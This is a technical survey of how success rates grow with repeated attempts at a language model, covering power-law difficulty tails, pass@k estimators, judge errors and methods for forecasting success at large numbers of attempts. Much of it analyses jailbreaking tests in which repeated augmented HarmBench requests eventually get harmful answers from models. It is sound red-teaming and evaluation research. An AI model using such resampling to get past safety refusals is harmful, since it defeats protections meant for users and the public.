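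Unlike F(N), Hutter's sum weights each feature by its frequency θ, because a rare feature is also rare in the test. The theorem still applies once the density includes these weights. The number of features with frequency near θ is proportional to θ^(−1−1/(1+α)), and multiplying by the weight θ gives θ^(−1/(1+α)). Matching this to θ^(b−1) gives Hutter's exponent, b = α/(1+α). With α = 1, the error falls as one over the square root of n. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) uses the same result as a starting point for data with a more complex structure.

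### Levi's model of repeated attempts

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, extended Hutter's idea from training to repeated attempts and derived the beta formula before Schaeffer and colleagues did. In this model, the system has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, and the probability of failure follows a beta distribution across prompts.

Because Levi's distribution describes failures, its two parameters have swapped places. Levi's β controls how many prompts almost always fail, and the share of prompts without a success falls as N^(−β). It is the tail exponent b under another name, and the worked example above would be Beta(4, 0.4) in Levi's notation. (Readers who compare the papers should also know that Levi misquotes Hutter's exponent as 1/(1+α). The slip doesn't affect the model of repeated attempts.)

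Levi fitted the model to the success rates that Brown and colleagues had measured on mathematics and coding problems. The fitted β was around 0.35, and α was between 2 and 20. With β = 0.35, these values of α give an average p between about 15% and 2%. The fits reproduce the measured curves well, but they have three adjustable constants: α, β and a factor that multiplies the success rate so that it can level off below 100%. Levi obtained similar curves from a rival model in which the attempts are correlated, so a good fit alone does not establish that differences between prompts are the cause.

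Levi points out that F(N) is a Laplace transform, a mathematical operation that can be reversed, so a perfectly known curve would determine the entire distribution of difficulty. Measured curves may not be precise enough to do this. In the worked example, the original distribution and its two altered versions have entirely different tails, but their curves agree to within a fraction of a percent up to N = 100.

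### Distributions measured in tests

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation on existing data from the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and from jailbreaking tests, mostly on commercial models, that used 159 HarmBench requests. They first plotted a separate curve for each problem and request and found the expected exponential decay.

This confirmation is weaker than it appears, because they computed the curves from the number of successes among all the attempts at a prompt. If s of n attempts succeeded, their formula gives a failure probability close to (1 − s/n)^N whenever N is much smaller than n, so the curve would look exponential even if the attempts had influenced one another. The repeated sessions of Bay and Yearick are better evidence that p stays constant, since p hardly drifted in them.

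For every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, the histogram of p had a tail towards zero that resembled a power law. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave a harmful answer to every request within the sampling budget, so it lacked the tail of hard prompts that a power law requires. For the other models, a Kumaraswamy distribution fitted well once Schaeffer and colleagues added a third parameter for the largest possible p. Without that parameter the fits were poor, because in most cases even the easiest prompts had a p of only about 0.01 or 0.1. The parameter changes the constant in the power law but not the exponent, which depends only on the shape of the distribution near zero.

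The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted directly to the success curves range from 0.19 to 0.37 for the Pythia models and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the commercial ones. Halving −log(success rate) therefore takes about 4 to 36 times as many attempts. For Pythia, these exponents agree closely with those implied by the fitted distributions of p. The agreement is looser for jailbreaking. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this is because Hughes and colleagues stopped attempting a request after its first success.

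Stopping early also makes the jailbreaking histograms less independent as evidence. If the first success comes on attempt T, the natural estimate of p is 1/T, but this is very imprecise. A first success on attempt 50 suggests p = 0.02 but is compatible with anything from about 0.0005 to 0.07. The share of requests with an estimate below 1/N is also the share with no success in the first N attempts, which is the measured failure curve, so a histogram of these estimates largely repeats the curve it is supposed to explain. This does not affect the Pythia data, because Brown and colleagues made all 10,000 attempts at every problem.

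With 10,000 attempts per prompt, a prompt with p well below 0.0001 will usually have no successes, so the data show how many such prompts there are but not how their values of p are distributed. The histograms support a power-like shape over the range of p that matters for the curve up to about N = 10,000, but the theorems concern the limit as p approaches zero, where there are no measurements.

A finite benchmark also cannot follow a power law forever. Its hardest prompt will eventually dominate F(N), which then falls exponentially, or levels off if that prompt never succeeds. In a set of 128 prompts drawn from the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, the smallest p would typically be around one in a million, so the power law could hold far beyond 10,000 attempts. But at N = 10,000 only about five of the 128 prompts would still have no successes, and the exact position of the curve would depend on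 those five.

### Where the hard tail might come from

None of this explains why p is distributed in this way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers may deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers may be more likely to pay attention to a data set if it produces a striking pattern such as a power law. Both explanations concern how people choose prompts and results, so they give little reason to expect the same exponent, or any power law, on a new set of prompts.

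A tail of this kind can also arise from problems that take several steps. Suppose that each additional step cuts p to a tenth, and that 40% of the problems that need a given number of steps need at least one more. Each tenfold drop in p then leaves 40% as many problems, and since 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4, the tail exponent is approximately 0.4. Levi similarly proposes that difficulty could depend on the length of the program needed to solve a problem. Testing this explanation would require measuring the number of steps independently, because the success counts do not include it.

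## Collecting attempts and judging them

The tail exponent depends on the distribution of p near zero, but a tester observes only a list of verdicts for each prompt, not p itself. The choice of prompts, the number of attempts at each, the stopping rule and the judge all limit what a fit can recover from those verdicts.

### How many prompts, and which

A success rate depends on which prompts are tested. Hughes and colleagues used only direct requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright and those that come with background material. Rates can also differ between subjects within one collection. Biroli tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 200 HarmBench requests in six subject categories. With one automatic judge, the typical p (the geometric mean) ranged from about 2% in the hardest category to about 7% in the easiest. With stricter judging, the differences between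 categories were no longer statistically significant.

For a fixed total number of attempts, using more prompts means fewer attempts at each. With 1.6 million attempts, a tester can make 10,000 at each of 160 prompts or 1,000 at each of 1,600. The first plan extends the curve to ten times as many attempts per prompt, but the second measures its shorter curve more precisely. If 78% of the prompts have at least one success, the standard error of that figure is 3.3 percentage points with 160 prompts and 1.0 with 1,600. These standard errors apply to the success rate on similar prompts in general. A tester who cares only about the 160 prompts tested can ignore the part of the error that comes from choosing them.

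A small set is also likely to miss the rarest kinds of prompt. When Biroli drew random subsets from 400 requests, each subset's failure curve followed the general curve until the subset's hardest request began to dominate it. Smaller subsets departed from the general curve at a lower N, and extra attempts at the same requests can't correct the departure.

### Fresh augmentations or repeated ones

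In jailbreaking tests, the tester also decides whether each attempt gets a new augmentation. Suppose that half of all augmentations of a request give a harmful answer with probability 0.2 and the other half never do, so that p is 0.1. The probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 65% if each attempt uses a fresh augmentation, but 45% if all ten share one, because half the time the shared augmentation never works. Biroli proves that sharing an augmentation can never raise this probability.

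Real augmentations vary in this way. Hughes and colleagues took altered prompts that had produced a harmful answer and sent each 100 more times. On average, between 15% and 46% of the new answers were harmful, depending on the model. These prompts had already worked once, so they are not typical augmentations, but even they usually failed.

Either design can estimate p. Biroli measured the same requests once with 100 augmentations and 300 answers to each, and once with 10,000 augmentations and one answer to each. On a logarithmic scale, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.85 for one model and 0.96 for another. However, treating the 30,000 answers in the first design as independent attempts will overstate the precision of the result.

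### Estimating the success rate from n attempts

Suppose a prompt has c successes in n attempts, with n fixed in advance. Substituting c/n into the one-prompt formula gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^N as an estimate of the prompt's success rate at N, but this estimate is too low on average. With p = 0.01, for example, the true success rate at N = 100 is 63%, but the estimate from 100 attempts averages only 47%.

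Schaeffer and colleagues use an estimator from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which removes this bias:

estimated success rate at N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Here C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and N = 3, 56 of the 120 possible choices contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The obvious formula gives 49%. If fewer than N attempts failed, every choice contains a success and the estimate is 100%.

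The estimator is unbiased because any N of the n attempts are a fair trial of N attempts, which fails with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging over every choice of N attempts keeps the same expected value and reduces the noise.

The formula works only up to N = n, since 101 attempts can't be chosen from 100. For N above n, no estimate based on c can be right on average at every p, because its expected value is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the true success rate at N is a polynomial of degree N. Estimating success rates beyond n attempts therefore requires an assumption about how p varies between prompts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. One of its tests allows a total of 10,000 attempts for a benchmark of 100 to 200 problems, which leaves at most 100 for each.

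### What zero successes can mean

A prompt with no success in n attempts might have p = 0 or a very small p. For n = 10,000, the probability of seeing no success is 100% if p is zero, 99% if p is one in a million, 90% if it is one in 100,000 and 37% if it is one in 10,000. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the usual upper limit on p at 95% confidence.

The first three cases are nearly indistinguishable in the data but lead to very different forecasts. With a million attempts, the success rate for the prompt would be zero, 63% or nearly 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a resolution limit of about 1/n. The limit is not sharp, because a prompt with p = 1/(2n) still has a 39% chance of at least one success in n attempts.

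Prompts without a success have to stay in the analysis, as "none in n attempts", because leaving them out can inflate the typical p. Biroli's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cover 100 requests with 1,280 answers to each, and 80 of the requests had usable fits of their own. The typical p was about 13% when estimated from those 80 and about 6% in a joint fit to all 100.

### Stopping at the first success

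Brown and colleagues ran the full budget on every problem, whereas Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success. Stopping early saves a lot of money, because a prompt with a chance of success per attempt of p = 0.01 needs 100 attempts on average instead of the full 10,000.

It also replaces a count of successes with a single waiting time, T. In 10,000 attempts, the same prompt would succeed about 100 times, enough to estimate p to within about 10%. The estimate from a single waiting time, 1/T, is imprecise, as noted earlier, and also biased upward. It averages 4.7% when p is 1%, because an occasional very early success produces a very large estimate.

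When sampling stops at each prompt's first success, the share of prompts that succeeded within N attempts is still an unbiased estimate of the success rate for any N up to the budget. The Chen estimator becomes biased, because the results determined the number of attempts. With one success in T attempts, it equals N/T, or 1/T at N = 1. The resampling that Hughes and colleagues describe is also biased, because it shuffles late successes into early positions.

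If F(N) follows a power law with tail exponent b, this reshuffling divides the estimate of F(N) by about 1 + b when N is far below the budget and leaves it unchanged at the full budget. With b = 0.4, the estimated share of unbroken requests is 29% too low over most of the curve. The error shrinks to zero as N approaches the full budget, which makes the end of the curve look flatter than it is.

In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues call early stopping a second-order issue that changes neither their theorems nor their main figures. The theorems are unaffected because they concern the true distribution of p. Early stopping is more likely to affect the estimates, which is consistent with the looser agreement between the jailbreaking exponents. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting a distribution of waiting times instead, with an allowance for requests that had no success in 10,000 attempts.

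Besides requiring fewer samples, early stopping makes it easier for people to check the results. Sampling ends at the first answer flagged as a jailbreak, so each request has at most one, and Hughes and colleagues could review them all. By contrast, Biroli's judges flagged about 180,000 of the four million answers in one full run.

But a false alarm then does more damage, because it ends the run. To prevent some false alarms, Hughes and colleagues did not let a run stop on an answer of 50 words or fewer, or on one that mostly repeated the request. Those that remained produced the plateaus described earlier. A request with a false alarm at attempt 300 has had 300 failures, not 10,000, and its later results are unknown. Medical statisticians have methods for similar records from patients who leave a study early, and these methods would work here if false alarms were equally common on hard and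 easy requests.

### How judge errors accumulate

If a judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success with probability ε, and its errors are independent, then the probability that it records at least one success in N attempts at a prompt with p = 0 is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. The table shows this probability.

| False positives per attempt | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
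| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |

If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, which is accurate enough for most purposes, it will still mark 63% of wholly safe prompts as broken after 10,000 attempts on each. False positives also hide the prompts that are hardest to break. With a false-positive rate of ε, no prompt can appear to have a per-attempt success probability p much below ε, so beyond N = 1/ε attempts the measured failure curve falls exponentially, whatever the true distribution of p.

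Missed successes do less harm if they are random. A judge that misses a random half of the successes halves every p, so reaching a given success rate takes about twice as many attempts, but the tail exponent stays the same.

Systematic misses are worse. If the reference answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, the judge rejects every correct solution, and more attempts help only if the model happens to make the same mistake. One such problem among 128 can permanently add as much as 0.8 percentage points to F(N), which is about a sixth of the remaining failures when F(N) has fallen to 5%. Tests for code can reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones, and Brown and colleagues report such errors in their own software results.

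### An audit of two judges

Biroli had two automatic judges score the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them as harmful, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Only 0.12% were flagged by both. Biroli then hand-labelled 500 answers from a separate run of four million without seeing the judges' verdicts, and set aside 37 as unclear.

| Verdict of the judges | Answers in the run | Harmful among those labelled |
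|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite flagged, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite flagged, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench flagged | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither flagged | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

Weighted by the size of each group, 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's were right, so HarmBench's flags were much more reliable. But the judges may also have missed many harmful answers. In the last row, three of the 96 unflagged answers sampled were harmful. This is a small sample, but if the same rate holds for the whole group, it contains about 119,000 harmful answers, four times as many as all the flagged groups together. The true rate of harmful answers would then be about 3.7%, close to Granite's 4.4% even though most of Granite's flags were wrong, and HarmBench would have flagged only about 6% of the harmful answers.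 A review of flagged answers alone, such as the one by Hughes and colleagues, can't detect harmful answers that the judges missed.

False positives matter most on the hardest requests, where there are few real successes to outnumber them. On the 20 hardest, Granite flagged about 1.4% of answers, and nearly all of those flags were false. At that rate, a request with no real successes has a 76% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, the number of requests still unbroken, out of 400, was 0 according to Granite, 5 according to HarmBench, and 39 if both judges had to flag the same answer. So the same answers can give an F(10,000) anywhere from zero to almost 10%, depending on how they are judged.

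One possible correction is to estimate ε together with the distribution of p. Biroli tried this with a single ε for all requests and obtained about 0.003 for Granite on this model. The audit suggests that ε is not the same for all requests, since the false-positive rate on the hardest ones was more than four times as high.

### False positives in code

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when a program keeps generating solutions until one passes a set of tests. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, then used much larger sets of hidden tests to find which of the accepted solutions were wrong.

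Suppose that each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of producing a correct solution and a 0.5% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the tests. The first solution to pass is correct two times out of three. More attempts make it more likely that some solution passes, but they do not change these odds. The measured success rate therefore approaches 100%, while the chance of accepting a correct solution levels off at two thirds.

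Weaker models had more false positives among their accepted solutions. In many cases, their accepted solutions were correct less often than a strong model's first attempt, so no number of attempts could bring them level with the strong model. When Stroebl and colleagues also penalized accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. It would have been invisible if the original tests had been used both to accept solutions and to measure final success, as they are in many published success rates. Proof checkers avoid the problem because they accept only valid proofs.

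### Spending more attempts on hard prompts

Running the same number of attempts at every prompt is wasteful if the aim is to learn about large N. Whether p is 0.25 or 0.75 makes no practical difference to the success rate at N = 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the prompt with the fewest attempts. In practice, this means cycling through the prompts that have no success yet until each has one.

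They also derive the ideal allocation for a simple estimator when p is already known. The number of attempts at a prompt should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2N−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2N). For N = 1,000, prompts with p near 0.0005 should get the most attempts. A prompt with p a hundred times smaller should get only about a sixth as many, because all 1,000 attempts at it would almost certainly fail. The practical rule can't distinguish these two kinds of prompt until one of them succeeds.

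Adaptive allocation rules out the Chen estimator for the same reason early stopping does. A beta-binomial fit to the raw counts, which assumes that p follows a beta distribution, remains valid. The probability of a prompt's record is p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c) times the probability that the allocation rule made the choices it did. Those choices depend only on earlier results, so the second factor does not contain the beta distribution's parameters and does not affect which parameters fit best.

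The same argument applies when sampling stops at the first success. A prompt that succeeded on attempt T counts in the fit as one success in T attempts, and one that never succeeded counts as zero successes in n attempts. This gives the same likelihood, up to a constant, as the waiting-time distribution that Schaeffer and colleagues propose. The counts should not be converted to rates before fitting, because one success in two attempts would then look as certain as 5,000 in 10,000.

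The validity proof assumes that attempts are fresh draws with a constant p, which excludes methods that learn from earlier failures. It also assumes that p is above zero for every prompt. If one prompt can never succeed, the rule eventually uses the entire remaining budget on it. Capping the number of attempts per prompt would prevent this without invalidating the fit.

The evidence that adaptive allocation helps comes mainly from simulations, where it clearly beat equal allocation both when one prompt had p = 0.0001 and the others had p between 0.1 and 0.3, and when difficulties were spread evenly. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not easily separate its benefit from that of their new fitting method. Adaptive allocation also makes a good judge more important, because it concentrates attempts on the prompts where a flag is most likely to be false, and a single false flag makes it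 move on to another prompt.

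## Fitting the curve and extrapolating it

The estimator of Chen and colleagues works only up to N = n. Researchers have used five methods to forecast the success rate at larger N, which differ mainly in what they assume about prompts that have rarely or never succeeded.

The Beta(0.4, 4) example is a convenient test because an exact formula gives its true success rates. Suppose a tester makes n = 100 attempts at each prompt and wants to forecast the success rates at N = 1,000 and N = 10,000. The table shows each method's forecasts with enough prompts that chance hardly affects them.

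| Method | Forecast for N = 1,000 | Forecast for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 89.4% | 95.8% |
| Plugging in observed rates | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Straight line through N = 10 and N = 100 | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| Beta distribution fitted to three bins | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Beta distribution fitted to the counts | 89.4% | 95.8% |
| Anchored rule | 89.5% | 95.8% |

The last three methods assume a beta distribution, which is correct here, so the example favours them.

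### Plugging in observed rates

The simplest method averages the estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^N over the prompts, where c/n is a prompt's observed rate.

With n = 100, a prompt that succeeded once has an observed rate of 0.01, which implies a 99.996% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A prompt that never succeeded has an observed rate of zero and adds nothing to the forecast. The forecast is therefore 73.6%, the share of prompts that have already succeeded, whether N is a thousand or a million.

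In effect, this method assumes that the curve is flat beyond n. Feng and colleagues use it as the baseline for their own method. This is a weak baseline, because almost any method that allows for some further growth should do better.

### Drawing a straight line

Brown and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues both fitted the formula −log(success rate at N) = a·N^(−b). Taking logarithms a second time turns it into a straight line:

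log(−log(success rate at N)) = log a − b·log N

The tester estimates the success rate at several values of N up to n, fits a line to the points by least squares and extends it. In the example, the success rate is 40.7% at N = 10 and 73.6% at N = 100, so −log(success rate) falls from 0.899 to 0.306, which is 34% of its earlier value. Another tenfold increase in N should multiply it by 0.34 again, giving 0.104 and a success rate of 90.1% at N = 1,000.

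This line has b = 0.47 instead of the true 0.4, so its forecast is slightly too high. A straight line through log F(N) at the same two points is too flat and forecasts 88.3%.

Kazdan and colleagues object to fitting lines this way because the tester calculates every point from the same attempts, so the points are not independent measurements. For a single prompt, the tester can work out the number of successes from the estimated success rate at any one N, as long as that estimate is below 100%, and can then calculate the estimates at every other N. A hundred points close to a line are therefore weaker evidence for its slope than a hundred independent measurements would be, and the usual error formulas for regression will understate the uncertainty in the slope.

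The points also differ in precision, but ordinary least squares weights them equally. For a prompt with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the estimate at N = 1 has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. At N = 100, the estimate can only be 0% or 100%, and its standard deviation is 48 points.

A third problem would remain even with perfect data. Kazdan and colleagues consider a failure curve with two terms, one large but falling quickly and the other small but falling slowly. Measurements at small N mostly reflect the first term, although the second eventually becomes the larger one. Suppose that F(N) is 0.9·N^(−0.5) + 0.05·N^(−0.1) for N of 10 or more. A straight line fitted to log F(N) against log N at N = 10 and N = 100 forecasts that 1.7% of prompts will have no success after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 2.9%.

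These objections apply to the method of Brown and of Hughes. The poor forecasts that Kazdan and colleagues report for regression probably do not, because the regression they print uses a different formula:

−log(success rate at N) = a·log N + c

This takes the logarithm of the success rate only once, which makes the success rate a power of N, so it can exceed 100%. In the example, a line of this kind through N = 10 and N = 100 forecasts a success rate of 133% at N = 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues write that regression often predicted rates above 100%, which they cut to 100% before calculating errors. The formula of Brown and Hughes cannot produce such rates, since it makes −log(success rate) positive at every N. The appendix does not make clear which regression produced the plotted forecasts, but those above 100% must have come from a different formula.

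### Fitting a distribution to binned rates

Another approach is to estimate the distribution of p and calculate the curve from it, since the theorem links the curve to the density of p near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate this distribution from the observed rates. A beta or Kumaraswamy density can't be fitted directly to rates of exactly zero, because the density there is either zero or infinite unless α is 1. But the tester knows how many prompts have an observed rate below 1/n.

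Schaeffer and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and count the prompts whose observed success rate falls into each. For any choice of parameters, the distribution gives a probability for each bin. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts most probable, then either take b from the fitted distribution or calculate the whole curve by averaging (1 − p)^N over that distribution.

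The method's weakness is that it treats the observed rate as if it were p. In the example, 29.9% of prompts have p below 0.01, but only 26.4% have no success in 100 attempts. With three bins, divided at 0.01 and 0.1, the fit gives b = 0.46 and the forecast of 91.8% in the table. Both depend on the choice of bins. Kazdan and colleagues found the opposite error in their tests, where the method put too much weight near p = 0 and consistently underestimated success at large N.

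Schaeffer and colleagues report that their method estimates b with about a tenth of the relative error of a fitted line, or with the same accuracy using 100 to 10,000 times less computation. They tested this on synthetic data by generating outcomes from distributions with a known exponent, keeping only some of the prompts and attempts, and comparing the two estimates of b with the true value. On the real data from Brown and Hughes, where the true exponent is unknown, they used all the attempts and checked only whether the two methods agreed.

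The comparison also covers only b, not the success rate. The straight line in the example overestimates b by 17%, but its forecast for N = 1,000 is only 0.7 percentage points too high. So one method can estimate the exponent much more accurately than another but forecast only slightly better, at least when N is not much larger than n.

### Fitting a beta distribution to the counts

Kazdan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues avoid the bins by fitting the counts themselves. If p follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, then

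probability of c successes in n attempts = C(n, c)·B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

B(x, y) stands for Γ(x)·Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The formula averages the probability of c successes for a given p over all values of p. A computer then searches for the α and β that make the whole set of counts most probable (maximum likelihood). The fitted α is the estimate of b, and α and β both go into the exact formula for F(N).

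In the example, a set of 159 prompts with 100 attempts each would contain on average 42 prompts with no success, 16 with one and 11 with two. How these counts fall off determines the fitted distribution, which implies that about 60% of the 42 prompts will succeed at least once in the next 900 attempts. That would raise the share of prompts with at least one success by almost 16 points from 73.6%. Plugging in the observed success rates misses this entire increase, because it assigns the 42 prompts a rate of zero.

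The same inference is the main risk of the method. The counts give little information about how p varies among prompts whose p is far below 1/n, so the forecast depends on the beta distribution having the right shape there. Other families, such as the log-normal, may fit the same counts but give a different forecast. More attempts at the same prompts don't necessarily fix this, because Kazdan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited attempts, the forecast settles on the value implied by the best-fitting beta distribution, which they note need not be the true success rate.

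A beta distribution also has no group of prompts with p exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100%. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set in which half the prompts had p = 0.3 and the other half could never succeed. With equal numbers of attempts at every prompt, the forecasts for N = 1,000 were too high and improved only slowly as the budget grew. Feng and colleagues suggest an extra parameter, π, for the share of prompts that never succeed:

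success rate at N ≈ (1 − π)·(1 − C·N^(−b))

Kazdan and colleagues also tried such a mixture. Its extra parameter lets the curve level off below 100%, but is hard to estimate from prompts where no sample has yet succeeded.

Schaeffer's group had needed a parameter for the largest possible p to make their distributions match the histograms. Kazdan and colleagues worked out how to include this parameter in a fit to the counts, but found that it did not improve the forecasts.

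### Kazdan's comparison

For their main test, Kazdan and colleagues used recorded outcomes from the studies by Brown and Hughes, with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 prompts. They gave each method a small part of this record, averaging 1 to 100 attempts per prompt, and compared its forecasts for N from 10 to 1,000 with the success rates in the full record. The beta fit to the counts gave the most accurate forecasts for nearly every model, sampling budget and N. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than a third of theirs.

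The comparison was not entirely even. The beta fit used attempts allocated by the adaptive rule, which gives hard prompts more attempts, while the regression and the binned fit used the same number for every prompt. The regression was probably the version that can predict success rates above 100%. The description of the jailbreaking data is also puzzling, because it mentions AdvBench and 10,000 outcomes per prompt, whereas Hughes and colleagues describe using HarmBench and stopping at the first success. This mismatch doesn't affect the results for mathematics and programming problems.

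A simulation by Kazdan and colleagues separates the effect of the fitting method from the effect of how attempts are allocated. They drew 64 values of p uniformly between 0 and 1, allowed 256 attempts in total and forecast the success rate at N = 1,000. The table shows typical errors, which are the square roots of their mean squared errors.

| Fitting method | Equal allocation | Adaptive allocation |
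|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution fitted to the counts | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Beta distribution fitted to bins | 17 points | 5 points |

With only four attempts per prompt, the fitting method mattered much more than the allocation. But this was an easy case for the fit to the counts, because a uniform distribution is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, and the true success rate is about 99.9%.

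### Anchoring the forecast to the last measurement

Feng and colleagues estimate b from the counts in the same way, but discard the fitted β. In its place they use the success rate measured at n. If F(N) is already following a power law at n, then F(N) equals F(n) multiplied by (n/N)^b, and

success rate at N = 1 − (1 − success rate at n)·(n/N)^b

In the example, 26.4% of prompts have no success at n = 100. A tenfold increase in N multiplies this share by 10^(−0.4), or 0.398, which leaves 10.5% and gives a forecast of 89.5%. Anchoring helps because the forecast starts from a measured rate. If the real distribution of p is not quite a beta distribution, the fitted curve may give the wrong success rate at n, and the anchored rule corrects that error before extrapolating.

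The rule fails when n is too small for the power law to hold yet. For one combination of attack, model and judge, Feng and colleagues fitted α = 0.54 and β = 16.16. With these values, the rule would forecast that F(N) falls to 29% of its value at n = 10 by N = 100, but in the fitted distribution it falls only to 45%. Feng and colleagues correct for this by replacing each number of attempts N in the power law with N + β + (α − 1)/2. This correction requires β, so the simpler rule is best kept for larger n.

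They also derive a formula for the standard error of b when it is estimated from the counts. For the Beta(0.4, 4) example with 159 prompts, the standard error is about 0.054 with 50 attempts per prompt, 0.048 with 100 and 0.040 with 1,000. Making twenty times as many attempts per prompt therefore reduces the error by only a quarter. Testing 1.8 times as many prompts at 50 attempts each would have the same effect.

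With a total budget of 10,000 attempts, they found that about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts gave the most precise b in this example. When they divided 800 attempts of real data in three ways, the average forecast error was 3.5 points with 40 prompts, 3.0 with 80 and 3.4 with 159. With ten times the budget, the three errors lay between 2.15 and 2.27 points. (The table with these results gives both totals as ten times larger than the numbers of prompts and attempts imply.)

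With n = 100 and a standard error of 0.048, the 95% interval for b is about 0.31 to 0.49. Putting both ends into the anchored rule gives an interval of 87% to 91.5% for the success rate at N = 1,000. Feng and colleagues construct their intervals this way, treating the measured success rate at n as exact. In the example, about 40% of any error in that rate would carry over to the forecast, so the real uncertainty differs somewhat from the interval.

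### Feng's test on twelve combinations

Feng and colleagues tested the anchored rule on 159 HarmBench requests. They combined three attack methods (random changes to the text and two models trained to write attack prompts) with two target models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, and two automatic judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they ran 10,000 attempts per request. They then drew 100 of these attempts at random, forecast the success rate at N = 1,000 and compared the forecast with the rate in the full data, repeating the draw five times.

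The average error was 1.66 percentage points for the anchored rule and 12.04 for plugging in. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the anchored rule, but the twelve errors in the results table average 1.66.) For one combination, with only ten attempts per request, the anchored rule forecast a success rate of 93.05% at N = 50 and plugging in forecast 70.57%. The measured rate was 93.3%.

The straight line of Hughes and colleagues is a fairer comparison for the anchored rule than plugging in, which can hardly extrapolate at all. Feng and colleagues include the straight line and the full beta formula as variants of their own approach. The anchored rule had the lowest average error of the three in both settings they compared, n = 100 with N = 500 and n = 200 with N = 1,000.

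Nine of its twelve forecasts were below the measured rate, two were above it and one was exact. The largest error was for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, where the forecast was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. The forecast share of requests without a success was therefore 17.5%, about 1.5 times the measured 11.4%.

Where the success rate was close to 100%, small errors in percentage points again corresponded to large relative errors in F(N). In one combination, the forecast success rate was 99.71% and the measured rate was 99.97%, so the forecast share of requests without a success (0.29%) was about ten times the measured share (0.03%).

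The rule's forecasts could be accurate even when the beta distribution fit the counts poorly. Feng and colleagues' statistical tests found the distribution compatible with the counts in nine of the twelve combinations. In the two clearest failures, the forecasts were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points. The largest error occurred in the remaining combination, which the tests classed as marginal.

Real records often contain more attempts for some requests than for others. To imitate this, Feng and colleagues gave each request a random number of attempts between 1 and 2n, which made the forecasts less accurate. With an average of 50 attempts and N = 200, the full beta formula did better than the anchored rule by 0.8 points, understandably, since uneven data have no single n at which to anchor. At larger budgets the anchored rule regained a lead of 0.2 points.

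### How many attempts a target would take

The anchored rule can also run backwards. A tester who wants to know how many attempts would bring the success rate to a target τ can solve it for N:

N = n·((1 − success rate at n)/(1 − τ))^(1/b)

In the example, reaching 95% means reducing the share of prompts without a success from 26.4% to 5%, a factor of 5.3. Raising 5.3 to the power 1/0.4 gives about 64, so the forecast is 6,400 attempts. The exact beta formula gives about 6,630.

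Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows faster when the exponent b is larger, although they state the opposite. From the same starting point, b = 0.8 would require about 800 attempts to reach 95%, and b = 0.2 about 400,000. Their data agree with the formula. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, random text changes had a fitted exponent of 0.37 and one of the trained attack models had an exponent of 0.16. The random changes succeeded less often than the attack model at N = 1, but more often by N = 15, and reached 92.6% at N = 1,000, compared with 75.2% for the attack model.

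The required number of attempts is much more sensitive to b than a forecast success rate is, because 1/b is an exponent. In the example, changing b from 0.40 to 0.45 would reduce the required number to about 4,000, and changing it to 0.35 would raise it to about 11,600. Both values of b are roughly within one standard error of 0.40 for 159 prompts with 100 attempts each.

The published test of this inverse rule involves a much shorter extrapolation. Feng and colleagues used n = 200 to forecast the number of attempts needed for a 95% success rate in three combinations.

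| Measured number of attempts | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 484 | 466 | 4% too low |
| 320 | 382 | 19% too high |
| 223 | 197 | 12% too low |

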